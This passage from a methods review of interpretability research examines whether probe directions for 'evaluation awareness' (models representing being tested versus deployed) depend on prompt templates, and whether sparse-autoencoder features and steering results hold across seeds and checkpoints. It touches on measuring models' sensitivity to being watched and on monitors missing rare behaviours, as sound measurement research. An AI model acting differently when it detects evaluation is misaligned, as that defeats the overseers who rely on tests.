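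Polysemanticity would be an obvious explanation, but only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the threshold for both of their concepts. Directions were no more stable than neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a direction for each of 32 concepts in each dataset. The directions detected their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, yet the average cosine between the two directions for the same concept was only about 0.08. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

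Switching datasets is a much bigger change than switching templates. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Pascal bedroom images tend to be close views of a person or animal on a bed. The result therefore shows that labels depend on the images as a whole, but not which difference between the datasets is responsible.

### One contrast in 36 template pairs

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied evaluation awareness by keeping the content fixed and changing only the template. Noël crossed different ways of expressing the same contrast, whereas Devbunova had crossed context with format.

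Researchers usually build the direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation. They then measure how well the direction separates other prompts and compare the score across models. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, and combined them into 36 template pairs around byte-identical task text. One evaluation framing describes a trial watched by an oversight team. The deployment framings include a private chat, a production service that answers requests from an app, and an agent halfway through a job.

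The score came from 400 prompts in a public dataset, each labelled as testing or deployment. For each direction, Noël computed

$$\max_{\ell}\,\big|\mathrm{AUROC}_{\ell}-0.5\big|$$

where $\ell$ runs over the model's layers. This is the convention in the studies that Noël examined. Because of the absolute value, a direction that gets every prompt backwards scores as well as one that gets every prompt right. Here are the scores of four Qwen2.5 models when Noël paired the oversight framing with three different deployment framings:

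| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the agent framing would have concluded that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who used only the private chat would have concluded the opposite. The private-chat result depends on the smallest model, since the other three models' scores differ by just 0.002. Across all 36 template pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

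Correlations over four points are unstable, so the changes of sign could be noise. If the sign of each correlation were a coin flip, the probability that every one of the six evaluation framings showed both signs among its six partners would still be 0.83, so the presence of both signs proves little. Noël's better evidence comes from splitting the 400 scoring prompts into random halves and computing the slope for each template pair on each half. The two sets of 36 slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller samples, so the slopes depend mostly on the template pair and not on which prompts are in the scoring set. The check does not cover the choice of models, and a template pair with a positive slope on these four might have a negative slope on four others.

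The directions also depended on the templates. Two directions built from the same template pair but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different template pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. This comparison covered ten models from four families.

The 0.37 figure somewhat overstates how similar the directions are, because some of the template pairs being compared share one of their two framings. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all 36, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 between template pairs with no framing in common. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the directions do share something, but most of each one is specific to its template's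 wording.

The 0.9995 is also less reassuring than it looks, because a single task text was enough to produce a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the full one. Adding texts to the same template therefore adds almost no new information. This is not true of corpora with more varied items. In a set of question pairs from an earlier study by Manek, a direction built from one pair had a cosine of only 0.138 to the full direction.

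### Dividing up the variance

To measure how much the templates matter, Noël uses generalisability theory, a branch of measurement theory that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory calls each choice in a study's design over which results may vary a facet. Template and item are facets, and the model is the object of measurement, the thing that researchers want to compare. The reliability of a comparison between models is

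$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{mw}/k+\sigma^2_{mi}/n+\sigma^2_{res}/kn}$$

- $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models in their average score over all templates and items.
- $\sigma^2_{mw}$ is the template-by-model variance, which is large if different templates favour different models.
- $\sigma^2_{mi}$ is the item-by-model variance, the equivalent for items.
- $\sigma^2_{res}$ is the remaining variance.
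- $k$ is the number of template pairs and $n$ the number of item blocks, which are equal-sized groups of items.

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and 0.80 is a conventional standard. A template that raised every model's score by the same amount would not lower it, because the differences between models would stay the same. (A separate coefficient, $\Phi$, does count such shifts and applies when the level of a score matters.)

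Suppose the four variances, in the order of the list, are 1, 4, 0.3 and 0.7:

| Template pairs | Item blocks | Denominator | $E\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 + 0.3 + 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 + 4 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.03 + 0.0035 | 0.81 |

Even unlimited items barely help a study with one template pair, because the 4 stays in the denominator. With many templates, the item term makes up more of the remaining error, so adding items becomes worthwhile.

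Noël's Qwen2.5 results are more extreme than this example. The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores, and the template-by-model variance was 13.4 times the item-by-model variance. With one template pair and one item sample, $E\rho^2$ was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited template pairs, with the number of items unchanged, would raise it to 0.541. The ranking of the four models also varied greatly across the 36 template pairs. Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all rankings agree and near 0 when there is no overall agreement, was 0.066.

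The team can apply the same calculation to features within one model. If it ranks 16,384 features by their response to apologies, the feature becomes the object of measurement, and the feature-by-template variance determines how much the ranking would change with other templates.

Some of the variation came from how the analysis was implemented rather than from wording. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published description of the method. They differ in choices such as which layers enter the maximum, whether the average over tokens includes whitespace, whether long prompts are shortened, and how the file encodes line breaks. When the version was added to the analysis as another facet, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, the encoding of line breaks alone reversed the sign of a main result. Researchers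 can remove much of this disagreement by stating their choices or publishing their code, but not by adding templates.

### A direction without content

A score also needs something to be compared with. A null comparison runs the same analysis where the claimed concept cannot be present, and Noël's main version, one of several kinds of random baseline, removes the meaning from the direction while keeping everything else. Manek's direction is an average over 204 questions, each in two versions with different answer letters. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two versions of question $i$, the control direction is

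$$d(s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(a_i-b_i)$$

where $n$ is 204 and each $s_i$ is randomly +1 or −1. The signs scramble which version counts as evaluation.

For the four Qwen2.5 models, such a direction reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, although one might expect it to score zero. This is partly because the scoring rule counts an AUROC of 0.4 as a success and then keeps the best layer out of 24 or more. The scoring prompts also contribute, because the "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier based on word counts separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993, so many directions that have nothing to do with evaluation will also separate them to some extent.

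Manek's released code formats the prompts in two ways, and there is no record of which one produced the published scores. In one format, only one model scored at least two standard deviations above its control. In the other, only two models did, and no model did so in both. The largest model's published score of 0.190 was below the average control score in both formats (0.220 and 0.203).

A failed test means that the score is no evidence that the model has the concept, though the model may still have it. The control also leaves some of the content in place, because random signs rarely cancel exactly. With Manek's varied questions the remainder should be small, since a control direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 to the real one. But in a corpus built on one rigid template, the differences $a_i-b_i$ may all be nearly the same vector. Flipping signs would then mostly return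 the original direction or its exact opposite, which the score treats as equal because it takes an absolute value. Such a corpus would need a different control.

### What survived reanalysis

Noël reanalysed two published claims. One, from Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), was that evaluation-awareness scores rise with model size, with a correlation of +0.600 over 15 models. After Noël subtracted what a meaningless direction would gain from choosing the best layer, the correlation was still +0.561. The result has not been tested with the sign-flipping control, which would require the original prompts and new runs on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

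Manek (2026) reported that, across 11 models, the layer with the highest score shifts with model size. When Noël resampled the items, the highest-scoring layer ranged over 26% of the model's layers in the median case and 83% in the worst. The shift with model size may be real, but the highest-scoring layer varies too much under resampling to establish it.

The two studies also disagree about whether scores rise or fall with size. Noël attributes this to their templates, which is plausible but not established. The studies also tested largely different models, and two of the released score files store layers and items in the opposite order from the others. The sign of the published relationship depends on which order is correct.

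### Were the templates too diverse?

The correlations may differ so much because Noël wrote an unusually varied set of templates. Noël argues that the set covers current practice without going beyond it, because the correlations in both published studies fall within the range of the 36 template pairs. This is weak evidence, because that range runs from −0.988 to +0.939, which is 96% of the possible range, so almost any published value would have fallen inside it.

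A better defence is that the texts are ordinary paragraphs that a researcher might well write. But they differ in the situations they describe as well as in their wording. A private chat and an agent's unfinished job are both deployment, and a model may represent them differently for good reason. The design uses only one wording for each situation, so the results cannot separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the wording. Measuring evaluation awareness in general requires varying both. A researcher interested only in agents could keep that situation and vary its wording, and might find much less disagreement.

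The small number of models in the main design is a more serious limit on the exact figures. Four models leave three degrees of freedom for estimating the variance between models. Even a simple variance estimate on three degrees of freedom has a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate, so the 0.8% is very rough. Noël repeated the experiment on two more series of models:

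| Models | Sizes tested | Range of correlations | Positive correlations | Variance due to model | Template-by-model ÷ item-by-model | $E\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 13.4 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 7.7 | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 2.1 | 0.263 |

The Qwen2.5 coefficient is 0.012 here and 0.018 in the main analysis because Noël recalculated it to match the other rows. In all three series, both signs occur, templates interact with models more than items do, and a single template pair falls far short of 0.80. But the sizes of the effects differ a great deal, and the Qwen2.5 figures that lead the paper are the most extreme. On OLMo-2, scores rise with model size for five of the six template pairs.

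### How many templates are enough

The number of template pairs needed depends on the variances, which a team has to estimate from its own data. Noël calculates that about nine template pairs would reach 0.80 on Qwen2.5 if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. The OLMo-2 estimates give ten. If the models differ only by the much smaller amount that Noël measured on Qwen2.5, no number of template pairs would be enough without more items.

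These counts treat the template pairs as independent, but pairs made by crossing two short lists reuse the same templates. Noël's 36 pairs combine only six evaluation framings with six deployment framings. An analysis that accounted for this gave the full design a coefficient of 0.257, compared with 0.629 for an analysis that treated the pairs as 36 separate templates. The first analysis also raised the requirement to 56 evaluation framings. Similarly, if the apology study compared each of its 10 apology templates with each of its 10 complaint templates, it would have 100 results but still only 10 ways to apologise.

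Many studies use far less variety. Heidari and colleagues, for example, took their 16 minimal pairs from an earlier study and used the same set for every model. Ranking the models by these scores would be unreliable, because another set of pairs might change the order.

Added templates will share habits of phrasing if one person or language model writes them all, so the estimated variance will describe that author's templates rather than apologies in general. Templates written independently by several authors would be a better sample. The team also has to decide in advance what counts as an apology, because a very loose definition would add variation that has little to do with the feature.

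Noël recommends reporting the score for every template pair, because an average hides the differences. Feature 9,310's mean activation of 6.0 on the apologies could come from activations near 6 on all ten templates, or from activations of 12 on five and zero on the other five. If the feature is active on only five, the team should look for what those five have in common and choose a narrower label.

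## Dependence on one dictionary

Suppose feature 9,310 has passed every test so far, responding to apologies with and without "sorry" and to templates by several authors. It is still one of 16,384 entries in a dictionary from a single training run. If the team trained a second SAE on the same activations with different random starting weights, the new dictionary might contain a near copy of the feature, several narrower features in its place, or nothing like it. In the last case, the feature's label would describe the first training run at least as much as the language model.

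### Why training runs disagree

Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss. If the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, every run would end at the same lowest value. An SAE's loss is not convex. Swapping entries 5 and 6 of a trained SAE, with their encoder weights and decoder columns moved together, changes neither the reconstructions nor the loss. With a convex loss, averaging the weights of the original and swapped SAEs would give an SAE at least as good as either. Instead, entries 5 and 6 become identical blends of the originals, and the averaged SAE reconstructs worse.

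The swapped dictionary contains the same features as the original, so this ambiguity is harmless. But training can also reach different local optima, solutions that no small change improves, whose features differ. One run may end with a single entry for all apologies, and another with separate entries for formal and casual ones. Training takes small steps that lower the loss, so it rarely passes through the worse dictionaries that lie between the two.

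### Matching features between dictionaries

The order of the entries is arbitrary, so entry 9,310 in a second dictionary has no special connection to entry 9,310 in the first. Researchers therefore match each entry to the one with the closest decoder direction, measured by cosine, and usually require a cosine of at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Such a match would almost never occur by chance, since in a space of 2,048 dimensions the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 still differ considerably, because projecting one onto the other keeps only 49% of its squared length.

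Matching each feature to its closest counterpart in the other dictionary can give two features the same match. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by pairing features one-to-one in the way that maximizes the total cosine similarity. Suppose feature A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.2 with two entries in the other dictionary, and feature B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.75 with the same two. Both features are closest to the first entry, but the algorithm pairs A with the first and B with the second, for a total of 1.65.

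### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs matched it to the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, shared 42% of their features. SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared 30%.

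They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

Many of these unmatched features, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, have good descriptions. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers tested how well it predicted which of 200 text passages activated the feature. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, where guessing would score 0.5. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and an unrelated description. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for their high scores, and shared features scored better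 on average, but a convincing description does not show that a second run would find the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, chose one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its features. That count divided by 95 is the feature's estimated reappearance rate. The average rate was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. (Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size.)

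To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of each to zero. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens, 0.18% compared with 0.44%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, removing the stable features did far more damage to the SAE's reconstructions and to GPT-2's next-word predictions when it ran on those reconstructions. The test removed features in random groups, so it doesn't show that any particular unstable feature is unimportant.

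The descriptions of stable and unstable features also differed. Among features whose descriptions predicted their activations well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of descriptions of stable ones. Typical unstable features respond to words that begin with "wr" or contain "cran".

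These features rarely reappear individually, but together they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues explain this with an artificial example of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe a crowded plane about equally well, so which set an SAE learns depends on its starting weights. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so researchers learn little about any one feature by locating the region.

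### Why 42% and 75% are both right

The average reappearance rate is also the expected share of features that find a match in one other run, so the two headline figures are the same kind of quantity. They come from different experiments:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of one feed-forward block | Residual stream |
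| Dictionary size | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Requirement for a match | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any feature |
| Share matched | 42% | About 75% |

One-to-one pairing explains little of the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to the Hungarian algorithm, they got almost the same set of matched features, and Paulo and Belrose found that dropping the algorithm barely changed their shared fraction. Longer training raises agreement, so the difference in tokens should have favoured the Pythia SAEs. The remaining possible explanations are the model, the type of activation, the dictionary size and the extra condition on the encoder. Neither study applied its matching rule to the other's dictionaries, so nobody knows how much each contributes. A stability figure is therefore hard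 to interpret without the matching rule and the dictionary size.

### Width, sparsity and training data

Small dictionaries tend to be more reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE whose 15 features matched 93.3% of the time across five runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the largest SAE also allowed twice as many active features per token. Gerasimov and colleagues found an exception at layer 4 of GPT-2, where enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share of features from 22% to 9%. The same change raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

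A larger dictionary can also replace one general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Suppose feature 9,310 splits into five, each active on a different fifth of the apologies and on no complaints. Each would have an AUROC of $0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.6$, because ties count as half. A search for the best single feature might then rank all five below a detector of some surface cue, even though together they identify every apology.

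Feature absorption leaves gaps in a general feature. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" if the dictionary also has an entry for "lion". The sparsity penalty favours this because only one entry has to be active instead of two. An apology feature could have a similar gap at "I beg your pardon", and researchers would miss it if their corpus lacked that phrase. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. They found no sign of it in their SAEs, though the available test was not designed for the kind of activations they used.

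The number of features allowed to be active at once also affects how many are stable across training runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, keeping the $k$ largest activations per token, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of two other runs. The stable share was 64% at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$. Most features never activated at $k=256$, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. A $k$ of 256 is extreme for Pythia-70m, whose activation vectors have only 512 dimensions.

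In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, the sum of the activations, were much more stable. At most 0.6% of their features were unstable, but they explained only 83–86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had similarly found, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, that ordinary SAEs of this type learned similar features across two seeds, while SAEs trained only to preserve the language model's output did not.

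More training makes dictionaries more stable only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The choice of training text can matter more than the seed, because training improves reconstruction only of what the text contains. An SAE trained on children's stories would gain little from an entry for legal citations. Studies of seeds usually don't measure the effect of the training text. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this makes their dictionaries easier to match.

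SAEs in a public collection can share a random seed as well as training data. Paulo and Belrose report, from personal communication with Google DeepMind's interpretability team, that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. If so, two Gemma Scope dictionaries are not independent runs, and a team that checks feature 9,310 against other dictionaries in the collection may overestimate the feature's stability.

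### Can consistency be raised?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should treat disagreement between runs as something to measure and reduce. Their measure is the average cosine over the pairs that the Hungarian algorithm chooses:

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|\cos\!\big(a_i,\,a'_{\sigma(i)}\big)\right|$$

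Here $F$ is the dictionary size, $a_i$ is a decoder direction in one dictionary, and $a'_{\sigma(i)}$ is the matching direction in the other. On Pythia-160M, SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations reached about 0.80.

We cannot infer the fraction of shared features from the average of 0.80, which could come from every pair having a cosine of 0.80, or from three quarters of the pairs being identical and the rest having a cosine of 0.20. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each SAE design, so 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what we should expect from an arbitrary public dictionary. Consistency ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent.

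Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism about consistency. If two dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly with at most $k$ active features, and different sparse codes always give different reconstructions, then the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scaling of their entries. The proof requires the data to include a special set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples, where $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary. For $F=16{,}384$ and $k=64$, that is about $10^{363}$ examples. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem does not show this, and real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly. Song and colleagues therefore treat their results on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a guarantee.

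Song and colleagues found the $k$-largest design among the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, found it less stable than SAEs with the older penalty. Differences in how the studies measured consistency may explain part of the disagreement. In Song and colleagues' experiments, SAEs with the older penalty produced many rarely active features with low cosine similarities, which lowered their average. The studies also tuned their SAEs differently, so the ranking of designs remains unsettled.

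Another way to raise consistency is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most frequently recurring ones to initialise a new SAE. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained fewer unstable features. But high agreement between runs is informative only if it isn't built into the method. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the stability of the archetypal SAE, a specially constrained design, to its initialisation and the metric used to score it.

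Some conclusions don't require individual features to match across dictionaries. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the features active when a model answers a question directly with those active when it answers after written reasoning. They removed the features common to both and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. On Gemma-2-2B, the results for individual questions correlated above 0.8 with those from a dictionary four times as wide and with those from a sparser one. Removing a whole set of features can have a similar effect in two dictionaries that divide the same information differently. However, these dictionaries were Gemma Scope SAEs, so their shared seed may have raised the correlations.

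Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, avoids relying on one dictionary. On Gemma-3-27B, 39% of the features active on either an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. The pattern held with a much larger dictionary, with a different sparsity, and on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from another team. Several dictionaries can therefore support the claim that the model represents meaning across languages, but they can't support the claim that feature 9,310 is the apology feature unless they all contain that feature.

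### How many new runs are enough

Suppose the team retrains its SAE $n$ times with new seeds and finds a match for feature 9,310 every time. If the true reappearance rate is $p$, the probability of this is $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability would be just 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}$$

| New runs, all with a match | Lower bound on the reappearance rate |
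|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A feature found in all five runs could therefore be absent from almost half of all possible runs. With ten runs, a single failure lowers the bound from 0.74 to 0.61. If the team checked 100 candidates whose true rates were all 0.55, about five would be found in all five runs. The bound applies only to new seeds, with the data, dictionary size and SAE design held fixed.

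Training even five more SAEs may take too much compute. Lim and colleagues instead used six statistics from a single run to predict whether a feature was stable, with an AUROC of 0.87 at $k=64$. The most predictive statistic was how close a feature's decoder direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Fitting the predictor requires several runs on at least one model, but the fitted predictor worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models. It helps a team decide which features to doubt, but computing the bound in the table still requires retraining.

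A match in direction may also be too weak a test. In image models, Li used Hungarian matching to pair features from different runs, then compared the effect of removing a feature with that of removing its match. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. The tested pairs included poor matches that a threshold of 0.7 would have excluded. But the rule that best predicted success in Li's development data required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96, far stricter than the usual threshold.

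For feature 9,310, the most relevant check is to repeat the whole search in each new dictionary. The team would rerun the apology corpus, check whether the feature's counterpart still ranks among the top features, and test it on held-out templates. A counterpart that no longer separates apologies from complaints should count as a failure, even if its cosine similarity to 9,310 is 0.75.

### Does stability show that a feature is real?

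A feature that reappears in every run is not an accident of one set of starting weights, but it may still have the wrong label. The word "sorry" is common and easy to represent with one direction, so a "sorry" detector would probably reappear in nearly every dictionary, and the team could mislabel it "apology" each time. Every run also uses the same training objective, so any distortion that the objective causes will recur too. Song and colleagues say that consistency is no substitute for testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, however, recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check", partly because stable features largely disappear when the language model's weights are random.

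Instability across training runs does not show that a feature is spurious. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, the SAE had 160 entries for 80 true features. The features learned in each run matched the true ones well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but matched those from other runs less closely, at 0.77, because different runs could arrive at different good approximations. Features for rare concepts are especially likely to be unstable. Discarding every unstable feature would mostly remove detectors of word fragments, but it could also remove a feature for a rare behaviour that a safety monitor is meant to catch. If such a feature has no match in another run, it is better to look for the concept in a combination of features or fit a probe to it directly.

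## Dependence on one model checkpoint

Suppose the team has retrained its SAE ten times and found a close match for feature 9,310, the apology feature, in every run. The team trained all ten SAEs on activations from one checkpoint, a single saved set of a language model's weights. If the developer had started training from other random weights, saved the model earlier, or fine-tuned it differently, the apology feature might have had a different direction or not existed at all.

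### What a second checkpoint can test

Checkpoints can differ in several ways, and each kind of comparison tests a different claim:

| What changes | Claim that the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Training seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data | The result does not depend on chance in one training run |
| Training step | The result holds at more than one moment in training |
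| Fine-tuning or compression | A label or probe still works after an update |
| Size | The result holds for larger or smaller models of the same design |
| Family | The result does not depend on one developer's data, architecture and tokenizer |

The team can apply feature 9,310 to the new checkpoint unchanged, which tests whether this direction still represents apology. This test makes sense mainly after fine-tuning or between nearby training steps, because models from different seeds do not share a coordinate system, and models of different sizes usually have activation vectors with different numbers of dimensions. The team can instead repeat the whole search, which tests whether the new model has its own apology feature.

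Repeating a feature search on other models can confirm a general pattern without confirming the feature's label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran one labelling procedure on chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?". Each model favoured a narrow vocabulary in its answers, and suppressing one feature in each reduced that vocabulary to between 9% and 40% of its usual rate. But the top feature was about philosophy of mind in Qwen, disclaimers about being an AI in Gemma, and encyclopedic accounts of AI capabilities in Llama.

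### When one checkpoint is enough

The best defence of single-checkpoint work is that some questions concern only one model. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) distinguishes a model artifact, which is one particular set of weights, from the procedure that produced it. A bank that wants to know whether the monitor on its deployed model works needs to study only that artifact. Testing models from other seeds would be expensive and would not change the answer, because the bank will never deploy them. In Clark's terms, the checkpoint is a fixed rather than a random factor.

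This defence does not cover claims about "language models" in general, because those claims include models the researchers did not test. It also stops applying when the developer replaces the weights, even if the product keeps its name. An audit of version 3 supports conclusions about version 4 only if someone has checked that the relevant results still hold.

### One positive result in 48

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) ran the same experiment on 48 checkpoints of Pythia, a public series of models whose weights were saved throughout training. The checkpoints cover six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Four families of tasks tested a plain contrast between answer formats, distracting surface cues, answers that go against a learned prior, and interference from related but wrong patterns.

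Xun trained new probes at every checkpoint. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.990 for every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own outputs improved much later. In the 12B model, the output's AUROC rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end of training.

The next test was whether the probe's direction could change the answer. Xun added the direction to the activations at one place in the model and measured $e$, the average change in the answer token's score relative to its strongest competitor. Random directions of the same length, added at the same place, gave a baseline:

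$$z=\frac{e-\mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

In 43 of the 48 cells, $z$ lay between −2 and +2. These are the results for three of the six sizes:

| Training step | 410M | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.83 | −2.68 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −2.65 | −2.48 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | +0.25 | −0.91 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | −0.03 | +0.75 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | +1.17 | +0.72 | +1.04 |
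| 64,000 | −0.79 | +0.45 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | +1.22 | −0.56 | −0.56 |

Steering significantly lowered the answer score in four cells and raised it in one, the 12B model at step 8,000. A study of only that cell would have found a nearly perfect probe, found that steering along its direction moved the model towards the right answer, and naturally concluded that the model uses the direction. The same study would have found that steering lowers the score at step 2,000 and has no effect at step 16,000.

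The positive result may be due to chance. If steering had no effect anywhere and the 48 values of $z$ were independent and normally distributed, at least one would reach +2.49 about 26% of the time. Xun also obtained +2.04 in an earlier phase of the study, but with the same model, so this does not show that another training run would give the same result.

The early harm has better support, because all 12 cells at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, though not all are significant. It may depend more on the relative size of the edit than on how the model uses the direction. Each edit had a length of 1, while the 12B model's typical activation along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so the edit went from 26 times the typical activation to less than half of it. Random edits of equal length do not control for this change.

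The many null results come from adding a single direction at a single place, on tasks about answer formats. No average effect on the grid exceeded 0.016, while a random edit to the 12B model typically changed the score by 0.033. Xun treats effects below this noise floor as unresolved, which seems to include the one positive result. Larger doses within the tested range did not help, but the study did not test learned interventions or edits at several layers, so it does not rule out steering these models by other methods.

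Xun repeated the experiment on two sizes of OLMo-2, another model family with public checkpoints. The probes again worked early and steering again had little effect, but the pattern was less pronounced. A rule set in advance capped the verdict at "weak" if fewer than three sizes were tested.

Xun also computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each checkpoint and found that a public copy of Pythia-2.8B was faulty. Checkpoints labelled as different training steps contained identical weights. According to a community report, the files for steps 0 to 6,300 were all the same. Anyone who used this copy to compare steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 would have compared a model with itself and found perfect stability. Xun switched to an intact copy.

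The 48 cells come from only six training runs, one for each size. They show how the result varies with size and training step, but not whether a second 12B run would show the same effect at step 8,000.

### Training the model again

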